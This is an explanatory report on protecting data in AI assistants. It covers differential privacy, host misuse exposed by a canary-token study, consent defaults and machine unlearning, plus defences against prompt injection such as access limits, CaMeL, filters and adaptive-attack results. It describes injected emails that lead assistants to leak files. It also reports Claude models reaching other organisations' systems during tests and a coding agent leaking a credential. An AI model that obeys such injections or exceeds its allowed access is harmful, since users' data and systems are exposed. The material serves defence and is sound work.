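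Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far any one example can change the weights and adding random noise to each update. The noise makes the model less capable. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model with an epsilon of at most 2. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than all of one person's data. If your account number appears in ten sequences, the effective epsilon is 20, which means its presence can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 485 million. Differential privacy therefore works best after the training data is deduplicated. It covers only what the model's weights reveal, so a deployer still has to protect the files that the assistant looks up.

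The main protection for those files is an access check at retrieval. Before the search system passes a document to the model, it confirms that the person asking is allowed to open it. Supabase's row rules do the same for a database, and would have prevented the Moltbook exposure. The check slows retrieval somewhat, and the index needs an up-to-date record of permissions, or a former project member may still get answers from the project's files. The check also can't correct permissions that were too broad from the start.

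An access check would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the request came from an authorised worker. A stricter rule could keep messages from strangers out of any answer that draws on private files, but then the email assistant could not look up an invoice for a supplier. Another option is to limit what the assistant can send out, which is part of the wider question of how much power an agent should have.

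Short retention limits what an intruder can find. A chat deleted after 30 days cannot leak from the log a year later, and the same applies to memories and indexed copies. But the assistant also forgets things users wanted it to remember, and investigators have less evidence. When Cato announced ReLeak on 3 December 2026, a customer that kept logs for 90 days had nothing from before 4 September, so it could check less than two weeks of the period in which all three flaws were open. One compromise is to delete the text of conversations early but keep a record of who asked, when, and which files the assistant opened. That record might show that the assistant had opened a stranger's email alongside confidential files, but not what it sent out.

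## Can the companies that hold the data misuse it?

They can, and customers have few ways to notice. The company hosting a model normally receives every prompt in readable form. Contracts and privacy policies limit what it may do with the text, but customers see only the model's answers.

A company can misuse data it was entitled to receive by later using it for a different purpose. For example, an email assistant needs an unpaid invoice to answer a supplier, but the company behind the assistant might later use the invoice to train a model, research new products or compile market data for sale. The rule against this is called purpose limitation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them.

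Under the GDPR, whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose is a matter of judgement. The criteria include how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the people concerned. Checking prompts for signs of fraud is fairly closely linked to running the service, but selling them is not. The GDPR covers only personal data, so a company must rely mainly on contracts and trade-secret law to protect a secret formula.

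| Kind of misuse | Example | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of promise | A host stores prompts that it agreed not to keep | Claim under the contract |
| Breach of law | A company uses patients' chats to target adverts without a legal basis | Complain to a regulator or sue |
| Permitted but unexpected | A provider trains on chats because the user never changed a setting | Change the setting or leave |

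A company that breaks a privacy promise may also be breaking the law. In the United States, which has no general equivalent of the GDPR, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat the broken promise as an illegal deceptive practice.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained canary tokens, planted fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. The tokens included unique web links and keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. McDaniel (2026) explains in *Dragos Canary Study* that each secret appeared in exactly one request, so any later use of it meant that someone had obtained it from that request. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported breaches at three companies, theft of prompts and ignored privacy settings.

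Many of the requests passed through several companies. A customer may send a prompt to a relay, which forwards it to a host or to a marketplace where the cheapest seller handles it. Every company on the route can see the whole prompt and answer.

Some of the secrets went to outside attackers, who had broken into at least three hosts. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three hosts knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Customers' real requests went through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied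 those too.

In other cases, the people handling the requests used the secrets themselves. Sellers on one marketplace offered models at the lowest prices and logged the requests they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One seller, in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Another relay had been quietly forwarding some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace, and later told Dragos it had stopped.

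In the third group of findings, systems at a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. They also opened links in about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a setting meant to stop a company from storing a prompt after processing it. Twenty-four days after one request, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy.

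The Chinese AI company MiniMax has given an innocent explanation for similar behaviour. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises the company's notice of 24 November, which attributes the visits to a security system that extracted and logged links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of the links. Some of these requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax switched the system off on the routes it had identified and deleted the logged links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

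A security check could explain the automatic visits, and somebody could have pasted a link into a chat from a log that held only links. A security check is a less natural explanation for another of Dragos's observations, that software tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in prompts to the unnamed lab's models. Even if security was the only purpose, few customers who chose ZDR would expect their private links to be opened.

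### Which company was at fault?

A canary token identifies the request that leaked, but several companies may have handled it. Suppose a request containing a token goes through relay A to host B, which offers a model made by lab C. If someone later uses the token, any of the three could be the source of the leak. Researchers can narrow this down by varying the route. If tokens also leak when relay D and host E handle requests to C's model, but never when A and B handle requests to another lab's model, C is the most likely source.

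Dragos had evidence of this kind, because the same automated visits followed when it sent prompts to US hosts that resold the Chinese lab's models. But a host can be at fault for a leak even when the lab opened the link. The host misleads the customer if it promises not to keep data and then forwards the request to a lab that made no such promise and perhaps never received the zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them ran through systems it could not identify.

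The experiment also can't detect misuse that doesn't involve opening a link or trying a key. A company could have stored every prompt and trained on it without triggering an alert. The findings are therefore a minimum estimate of misuse, and a host with no alerts may still have misused data.

OpenRouter, a large relay, responded by removing three hosts and withdrawing zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the research showed no breach of OpenRouter's own systems. OpenRouter had not named the three hosts by 1 December, so outsiders can't tell whether they are the same three that Dragos found had been breached.

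One host's disclosure shows how using customer data for a second, apparently harmless purpose can lead to its theft. Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for routine software testing, mainly on four days in June and July 2026, and kept them in a private online repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's AI coding agent then published a credential for that repository by mistake, and that an intruder downloaded the samples, including five planted credentials. Together AI says the collection was authorised, but the repository would have held no customer prompts if the company had not collected them for testing.

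### When the terms change

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train its models on consumer chats unless users opted out. Until then it had generally not done so, apart from chats that users submitted as feedback or that its safety systems flagged. Existing users saw a notice with a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch that was already set to allow training. They had until 28 September to choose, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 8 October.

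The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions on those accounts. It did not apply to business, government and education plans or to the API. For users who allowed training, Anthropic extended the storage period from 30 days to five years. The change affected only new or resumed chats, and Anthropic would not use deleted chats in future training. Users could switch training off later, but this would not remove their chats from models already trained on them. Whatever the setting, if a chat was flagged for breaking Anthropic's rules, the company could keep it for up to two years and the related safety scores for up to seven.

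Anthropic said real conversations would help it improve its models' coding and reasoning and detect misuse more accurately. It said it would keep the data for five years because models take a long time to develop. It also said it filters or obscures sensitive data and does not sell users' data to third parties.

These are reasonable aims, and the notice was much more open than a quiet edit to a privacy policy, which the FTC had warned in 2024 could be unfair or deceptive. The weak point is that the switch was preset to allow training. Some people who pressed "Accept" will have only wanted to get back to their work, but their chats still became available for training. Under EU law, a box ticked in advance is not valid consent, so a company that trains on European users' chats this way needs another legal ground. Companies often cite their "legitimate interests", which gives users a right to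 object.

Anthropic's new default was in line with its competitors'. Jennifer King and colleagues examined the privacy policies of six large US developers in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. A customer who objects to that default therefore gains little by switching to another big chatbot, and is better off changing the setting or using a business plan.

### The dispute over a DNA pattern

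A year later, a scientific discovery led a Claude user to wonder what had happened to his chats. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) describes an unusual pattern of repeated DNA near an enzyme, similar to the pattern that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR. About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, and Anthropic said they needed "only high-level direction" from its scientists.

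Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that the team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared its unpublished research with Claude. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) quotes him as calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding".

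Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations, but he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that the company's scientists had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. The Irish Times (2026) reported Anthropic's reply in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* The company said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. Mestre stopped using Claude anyway (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

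The similarity between the two findings is weak evidence of misuse. Anyone who searches the right data can find a DNA pattern because it occurs in nature, whereas a canary token exists only in the prompt that carries it. One biologist who criticised Anthropic's announcement argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. If so, two groups could quite easily have found the same cluster independently.

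Anthropic's denial is also hard to check. Its 2025 terms allow training on some consumer chats, so they don't rule out the possibility that worried Mestre. Whether they allowed it in his case would depend on his team's account type and settings. Prompting the model for memorised text would settle little, because a model can learn from a passage without being able to repeat it. The best evidence would be three records that Anthropic holds: the list of training data, the record of which employees opened which chats, and the agents' logs of their search. An independent auditor could compare these with the Copenhagen team's chats, which would be more convincing than either side's account.

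### Promises, audits and protected hardware

A zero-retention contract leaves a company with less data to misuse. It can also keep data out of court. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The order did not affect API customers with a zero-retention agreement. But such a contract doesn't stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive, and it may bind only the first company that handles the prompts.

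Customers also have to choose the right setting. OpenRouter can restrict a request to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints, but by default it allows hosts that may store data. Turning off training in the account settings excludes hosts that train on prompts, but not those that store them. Sending sensitive requests directly to the company that runs the model avoids relays and resellers, though that company can still be breached.

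Auditors can examine a host's storage settings, access records and contracts with other companies. They usually see only samples, and only the systems that the host shows them. They could miss an undisclosed forwarding arrangement, so it makes sense to combine audits with outside tests. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test its hosts continually, and says it will require validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status.

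Confidential computing is meant to make the host technically unable to read the data. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, whose memory the processor encrypts. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software requests a signed statement from the processor containing a hash of the software in that environment. If the hash matches that of the version the customer trusts, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only the trusted environment can decrypt it. The host's administrators can see that a request has arrived but should not be able to read it.

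The match shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. In November 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running models, on a server belonging to the AI host NEAR AI. NEAR AI (2026) reported that the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The company found no sign that the intruder had accessed stored conversations in its private chat service.

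A dishonest host also has physical access to its machines. In 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, by attaching a device to the memory. Confidential computing is still much stronger than a promise not to misuse data, because the host has to break the protection to read the data, while a host bound only by a promise can just open a log.

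### Can a company be made to delete what a model has learned?

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, but had turned it on by default for most users. It also alleged that the company had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it also used in services for business customers.

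The FTC's final order in May 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos from closed accounts, the face data it had derived without users' express consent, and any face recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos. The company paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deceptive practice of this kind. Losing the models was a more fitting penalty than a fine, because Everalbum would otherwise have kept the product it had built from the photos.

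Such an order would be harder to apply to a large language model. The misused chats might be a tiny part of its training data. Deleting the model would also affect millions of customers who had done nothing wrong. A regulator would therefore have good reason to prefer a remedy that removes only the misused data.

Machine unlearning aims to do this. In its strict form, the result must be indistinguishable from a model that never saw the data. If *M* is the training method, *D* the training data, *x* the record to remove and *U* the unlearning method, then for every set of possible results *S*,

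Pr[*U*(*M*(*D*), *x*) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*M*(*D* without *x*) ∈ *S*]

Retraining from scratch without the record meets this standard, but at the full cost of training. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a cheaper method. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Removing a record then requires retraining only the model that saw it. With *k* equal parts and *r* deletion requests spread at random, the expected number of models to retrain is

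*k* × (1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*r*)

With 20 parts, one request affects one model, which was trained on 5% of the data. Twenty requests affect about 13 models, and a hundred affect nearly all of them, so the saving disappears unless requests are rare. Each model also learns from less data, which can make it less accurate. Developers normally train a single large language model on all the data, so this method doesn't suit such models well.

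Developers of language models therefore mostly rely on approximate unlearning, which trains the existing model further until it stops producing the unwanted material. This takes much less computation, but it may only suppress the material. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After the researchers quantised the weights to 4-bit precision, the figure rose to 83%.

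A regulator that accepts approximate unlearning should test the model in every form the company runs. Even then, the model may hold material that the test questions failed to bring out. With a record of which chats were used to train each model, the regulator would at least know where to look, but the company has to start that record before training begins.

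## Which security engineering limits the damage?

The most useful measures limit what an AI system can do after an attack has succeeded, because nobody has found a way to block every prompt injection. The UK's NCSC has taken this view since at least August 2023, when Martin R wrote in *Thinking about the security of AI systems* that there were "no failsafe security measures" that would remove the risk. In December 2025, David C concluded that the best hope was to make attacks less likely or less harmful. In its interim advice of 20 August 2026, the NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC is still writing the formal guidance that will replace this advice.

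A rough formula shows why limiting damage can achieve more than blocking attacks:

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, 2% of them work, and each success exposes 10,000 files, for a total of 200,000 exposures. A filter that halves the success rate would cut the total to 100,000, while limiting the assistant to the ten files that a task needs would cut it to 200. Some files matter far more than others, so the real gain may be smaller. But the access limit still holds when an attacker rewords an email to get past a filter, because the access system blocks the other files whatever the email says.

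Attackers can also keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%, so some targets resist repeated attempts, but most still fail within a hundred.

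David C therefore advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker directly controls every tool the model can call. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if an organisation can't accept the risk that remains after adding safeguards.

### Taking powers away from the email assistant

The email assistant that answers the supplier can read private files, read mail from strangers and send messages, which is the combination Willison warns about. Any two of these are much less dangerous than all three. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* describes a "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two high-risk capabilities in one session. Every way of applying the rule prevents the agent from doing some useful work.

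| Change | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mail from strangers | Outsiders giving the model instructions by email | Hidden text in a shared file, or mail from a colleague's hijacked account | Answering suppliers and customers |
| No private files | Theft of contracts and payment lists | Theft of other mail, or false messages in the worker's name | Looking up the invoice |
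| No sending | Theft and fraud by email | Leaks through images that load automatically, or misleading answers to the worker | Replying without the worker's help |
| Only files the worker selects | Theft of any other file | A leak of the selected files | Searching for the right file |
| Replies only to the person who wrote | Sending data to a third party | Sending data to the writer | Forwarding and copying in colleagues |

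Restricting replies to the original sender fails when the supplier is the attacker, because the assistant would send the stolen payment list to an approved address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly warns that if a restricted environment permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible-looking message.

An option with fewer drawbacks follows from a rule David C takes from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading the supplier's email, the assistant could do only what the supplier could do, such as look up the supplier's own invoices. It could still answer the question, but it could not see the list of payments to everyone else. The company would have to keep an accurate record of what each supplier may see, and many companies have no such record for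 people outside the organisation.

### What each control is for

Least privilege limits an AI system to the access it needs, so an assistant that manages one person's mail shouldn't be able to write to every inbox. Permissions should also be checked before each action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, uses the old approvals to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check before each action could have stopped this early. The agencies also want separate agents for reading and acting, and no agent to be able to change its own privileges. These restrictions add administrative work, and an agent stops halfway through a task when its permissions are too narrow.

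Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. The malware in LiteLLM collected passwords and keys for later use, and a key that expires when a job ends is of little use to a thief the next day. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity, which lets a company cancel one agent's leaked key without stopping all the others. Neither measure stops an attack by malicious email, because the assistant acts on the email while its own credentials are valid.

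Isolation keeps a compromised agent away from the rest of the company's systems. The NCSC recommends a sandbox for higher-risk agents, and advises separating the agent from its supporting infrastructure and from the servers that run the model. It warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the sandbox itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that an isolated agent should have no write access to logs, so that it can't erase evidence of its actions. Isolation is inconvenient when an agent works on a user's own files, because somebody has to decide which files to allow into the sandbox.

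Limits on outgoing connections make it harder for an AI system to send data out or attack other systems. The NCSC advises denying connections by default and allowing only those a task requires. This advice followed a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model submitted malicious code to a real software project. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* reports that the agents had unrestricted internet access. A list of approved destinations can still fail if one of them passes data on, as Microsoft's Bing did in one of the ReLeak attacks on Copilot. The NCSC therefore also suggests proxies designed for the service they connect to, which can check what a request does as well as where it goes. Such limits make an agent that researches topics on the open web much less useful.

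Human approval is for actions that are hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples. They insist that designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent. People who approve a hundred harmless messages a day soon stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue, so it makes sense to ask only about unusual actions, such as sending a file to a new address. The approval screen should take the recipient and attachments directly from the tool call, because a malicious email could have influenced the model's summary. The agencies also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. For that reason, it seems doubtful as a general rule that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers as agents become more capable, a view that ICAEW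 reports.

Protecting memory and instructions stops one successful attack from affecting every later conversation. The harness can make the system prompt read-only for the agent and require a second employee to approve edits. It can also compare the prompt's hash with a trusted value before each session and refuse to start if they differ. Memory is harder to protect because it has to change. Zha and Wang's system protects it with a fixed format, but the assistant can then no longer remember anything that doesn't fit a field, such as a preferred language or meeting length.

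### Filters and trained resistance

These controls do not address how often an attack reaches the model's decision. A filter scans incoming text and removes or flags whatever looks like an injection. Developers can also mark outside text as data, repeat the user's request after it, or train the model to ignore instructions in documents. All these methods depend on a model recognising an attack. David C is particularly wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction.

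Published results for defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks are often misleading because the tests used a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original tests. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two that relied on marking text or repeating the user's request let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks but over 95% of the adapted ones. An online contest with more than 500 participants also produced hundreds of successful attacks on these two.

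*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more limited attacker, which had a small budget and could see only whether an attempt had worked. It still got past several filters protecting an agent that ran GPT-4o-mini. The success rate against PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 28.0% with adapted ones, and the rate against another filter, DataFilter, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard or a third filter, ProtectAI, because these filters removed harmless text that the agents needed.

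Adapted attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was open-ended. They got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the request specified everything, such as a new address to enter in an account, and 54.2% of the time when it left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". An injection can look like one more item on the list, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands finds nothing unusual. Asking the assistant to "answer the supplier's question about invoice 4417" is therefore safer than asking it to "deal with my inbox", though the broader request saves more time.

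Filters can still be worth having because many real attackers will try a standard attack and move on. Training a model to resist attacks also has little downside for the user. But it is a mistake to give an agent more power because a filter scored well on a fixed test.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Another approach lets the model be fooled but takes away its authority to decide what happens next. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known example. In the invoice case it would work roughly as follows:

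1. A model that sees only the worker's request writes a short program: find the supplier's email, extract the invoice number, look up that invoice, write a reply and send it.
2. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the invoice number.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
4. Before the reply goes out, the software checks those labels against fixed rules.

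Hidden text in the email can make the second model return the wrong invoice number, but it can't add a step that fetches the payment list. If the wrong number belongs to another supplier's invoice, the check in the last step should stop the reply. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in a similar way.

Narisetty and colleagues report that in the CaMeL researchers' tests, none of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. The agent using CaMeL completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one, and used nearly three times as much text. Progent, a simpler design, checks each tool call against a list of rules. It can be added to an existing agent, but a language model writes the rules, and an attacker could target that step.

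Narisetty and colleagues targeted this by disguising malicious actions as routine steps so that the rule-writing model would allow them. Progent held up, and the adapted attack succeeded slightly less often than the standard one (2.6% against 4.2%). This result may be due as much to the attack as to the defence, since the milder wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey. The agent ran on a small model, and the researchers work for a company that builds this type of product. They acknowledge the test's limits and don't regard the question as settled.

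Two later benchmarks make the earlier results less clear. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attack cases after a current model had resisted all the selected original ones. *INFUSE* (2026) tested versions of CaMeL and Progent adapted for command-line agents. The table includes both sets of results alongside the others.

| Defence and test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on tasks completed | Did attackers adapt to it? |
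|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, Ma and colleagues | 52.4% | 28.0% | Down by a quarter to a half | Yes |
| Progent, Ma and colleagues | 52.4% | 7.7% | Down by up to 7 points | Yes |
| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | 25.8% | 2.6% | From 45.2% to 25.8% | Yes, with one handwritten attack |
| Progent, *INFUSE* | Varied by model | No clear change | Down by 64–75% on three of four models | No |
| PromptArmor (a filter), *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 7.5% | 90% completed | No |
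| CaMeL, *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% completed | No |

The last two rows favour the filter, but they come from a test without adaptive attackers, the conditions in which filters do best. The sample also seems to have been small, since all the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit as few as 40 cases. With 40 cases, CaMeL and PromptArmor would differ by only two successful attacks. CaMeL's low completion rate is harder to dismiss, because Ma and colleagues also found that it protected best overall but reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of five models.

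*INFUSE* provides the clearest evidence against trusting a control just because it is based on a named design. A defence built into the model reduced attacks by a clearly measurable amount, but neither the adaptation of CaMeL nor that of Progent did. One likely reason is that an agent can do almost anything through a command line, so limiting which tools it may use restricts it very little. The result applies to these adaptations, not to every version of CaMeL or Progent.

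On balance, rules enforced outside the model have held up better against adaptive attacks than filters have. However, these rules have not yet been tested against attacks as strong as those Nasr and colleagues used on the older defences. Adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents is also still limited in scope, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026).

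Even a perfect version of CaMeL would leave some harm possible. It wouldn't stop a poisoned document from producing a false summary that a person then believes. Its designers also showed that private information can leak indirectly, for instance through whether a program stops with an error. Some tasks require outside text to choose the action. If a worker says "when a meeting request arrives, add it to my calendar", a stranger's email must be able to change the calendar. The usual answer is to ask the worker to confirm each change, which brings back approval fatigue.

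### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Software that enforces rules outside the model can have bugs that make those rules fail. Testing can miss them because it tries only some inputs. Formal verification proves that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. This used to be extremely slow, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

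In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. One set of proofs, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error. This is valuable because attackers commonly use memory errors to take over computers, but the guarantee covers only single-threaded programs and inputs up to a set size.

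Such proofs don't cover a model's behaviour, because a proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen, such as "the program never reads outside its own memory". "The assistant never obeys a stranger's instruction" is not exact enough, since a legitimate request from a supplier is also an instruction from a stranger. Even with an exact statement, an engineer would have to reason about billions of learned numbers that nobody designed individually. A mail library that has been proven correct will still deliver the stolen payment list, as it would any other message.

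Proofs could be more useful for the controls around the model than for the model itself. An engineer could prove that a mail tool never sends to an address outside an approved list, whatever text the model produces. The engineer would assume the model is unpredictable, and so would not need to explain its behaviour. Zha and Wang's proof about agent worms worked this way. People would still have to put the right addresses on the list.

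### What standards and official guidance ask for

Most official guidance on these controls is advisory. NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and a separate guide to "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the company's network. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend applying zero trust to agents, with a central service that decides whether to allow each request.

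EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. A company that claims to follow the standard has to meet them. A standard of this kind doesn't bind a company by itself, but a customer can require it in a contract. David C relates his advice to an earlier ETSI text and groups it under four headings: make developers aware of prompt injection, design the system to limit it, make attacks harder, and monitor for them. He puts the most weight on design.

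OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language models and has a separate list for agents that includes tool misuse. According to Narisetty and colleagues, OWASP also points out that a model used to screen for injections can itself be compromised by one. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests, among other measures, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. This agent may catch mistakes, but it could be vulnerable in the same way, so it shouldn't be the only safeguard against an attacker triggering a payment.

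The guidance agrees on limited access, layers of defence and human control of serious actions, but it fits less well with how companies use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out an assistant with access to a worker's private files and mailbox, which many office products now offer.

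### The cost of patching quickly

A company also has to fix the flaws in its ordinary software, and AI has made this more urgent. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, warns network defenders that advanced models can now discover vulnerabilities in software products. Attackers can use the same models, so a known flaw becomes more dangerous each day it stays open, although a hurried patch can break a working system.

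In November 2026 the US National Security Agency suffered an outage, one of several at large organisations within a week. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to the agency's rush to patch security flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* The government and the companies involved said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

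How quickly a company should install a security patch depends on whether waiting or installing it untested has the higher expected cost. Suppose an unpatched flaw carries a 2% daily risk of a break-in that would cost £1 million. Each day of delay then costs £20,000 on average. If an untested patch has a 5% chance of causing a £100,000 outage, its expected cost is £5,000, and the company should install it at once. But if isolation has already cut the daily risk of a break-in to 0.1%, a three-day delay for testing costs £3,000 on average, which is worth paying if the tests would prevent more than 60% of such outages. Limiting an attacker's reach therefore also gives the company time to test patches before installing them.

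For a hospital or a power grid, an outage may be as harmful as a break-in. Thapa, Chhetri and colleagues' *SoK* on critical infrastructure notes that these systems run continuously and offer few opportunities for testing. Their operators may have to disconnect a vulnerable component, or restrict what it can reach, until they can test a patch. Other companies can install the patch on a few machines first, as in a staged rollout of a new model.

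A patch to an AI server can also change the model's answers without causing an outage. Anthropic found this in August 2025, when replacing an old workaround exposed a hidden bug. After patching software that runs a model, a deployer should rerun its regression tests as well as check that the server is working.

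## How are incidents noticed, contained and repaired?

In two major cases from 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had signs of their models' misbehaviour in their own records for weeks or months before they understood what had happened. Stopping a misbehaving system is usually quick once somebody decides to do it. Repairs take longer, and nobody can undo some kinds of harm, such as data theft.

### What a log must contain

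An investigator who wants to know why an assistant sent the wrong file has to reconstruct the text the model received and everything the harness did with its answer.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot, host and settings | A change of version, server or reasoning effort |
| System prompt, with its edit history | An insider's edit or a faulty release |
| Retrieved files and messages, with authors and versions | Hidden instructions from an outsider, or a misfiled document |
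| Each change to memory, with the earlier text | When a false memory arrived and what it replaced |
| Tool calls, with inputs, results and credentials | What the agent did, and with whose authority |
| Approvals | Who allowed an action, and what the approval screen showed |

Each log entry also needs a timestamp and an identifier for the request it belongs to, because the harness, the mail server and other companies' tools usually keep separate logs. Without a shared identifier, an investigator may find an outgoing email but not the message that prompted it.

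Even complete logs can be hard to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan relied on a search by an AI agent that missed some other tests with internet access. The fourth case, from January, was found only in August, when staff were gathering transcripts for the research organisation METR.

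Anthropic then ran a much broader search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

Keeping this much text conflicts with privacy, but deleting it sooner leaves investigators with less evidence. A 30-day limit would have erased the transcripts of the January case, which took about seven months to come to light. Anthropic could keep them because they came from its own tests. A company that handles customers' mail has much less reason to store all of it that long.

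One compromise is to keep the full text for a few weeks, and longer only for sessions affected by a serious alarm. Staff would need a colleague's approval to read the text, and the system would record each time they did. The company can also keep a hash of each deleted message. If a supplier later produces the original email, a matching hash shows that it is the text the model read. These measures don't help if the first alarm comes after the deletion and nobody else has a copy.

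### Why ordinary alarms miss wrong answers

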